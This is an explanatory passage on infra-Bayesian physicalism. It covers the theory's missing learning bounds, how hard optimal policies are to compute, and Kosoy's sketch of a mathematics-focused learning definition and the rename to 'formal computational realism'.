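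They have not shown that a physicalist agent learns well. The 2021 theory included no bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns, though Kosoy told Filan that a simple bound might guarantee that if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent does as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still described the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap. As with ordinary agents, how hard it is to compute the best policy depends on the prior. With a prior like Solomonoff's, no computer could do it.

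Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning that concentrates on mathematics instead of physics. An agent cannot in general learn physics by experiment, because some experiments would destroy it. But if it has enough computing power and can ignore the side effects of its calculations, it can learn what programs output by running them. In the sketch, one part of the agent runs computations, another chooses which ones to run and writes a program based on the results, and a third uses this program to act in the world. Kosoy has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism", which is closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She adds that the theory could even count as a rejection of physicalism, since it holds that a physical theory has meaning only when combined with beliefs about computation.
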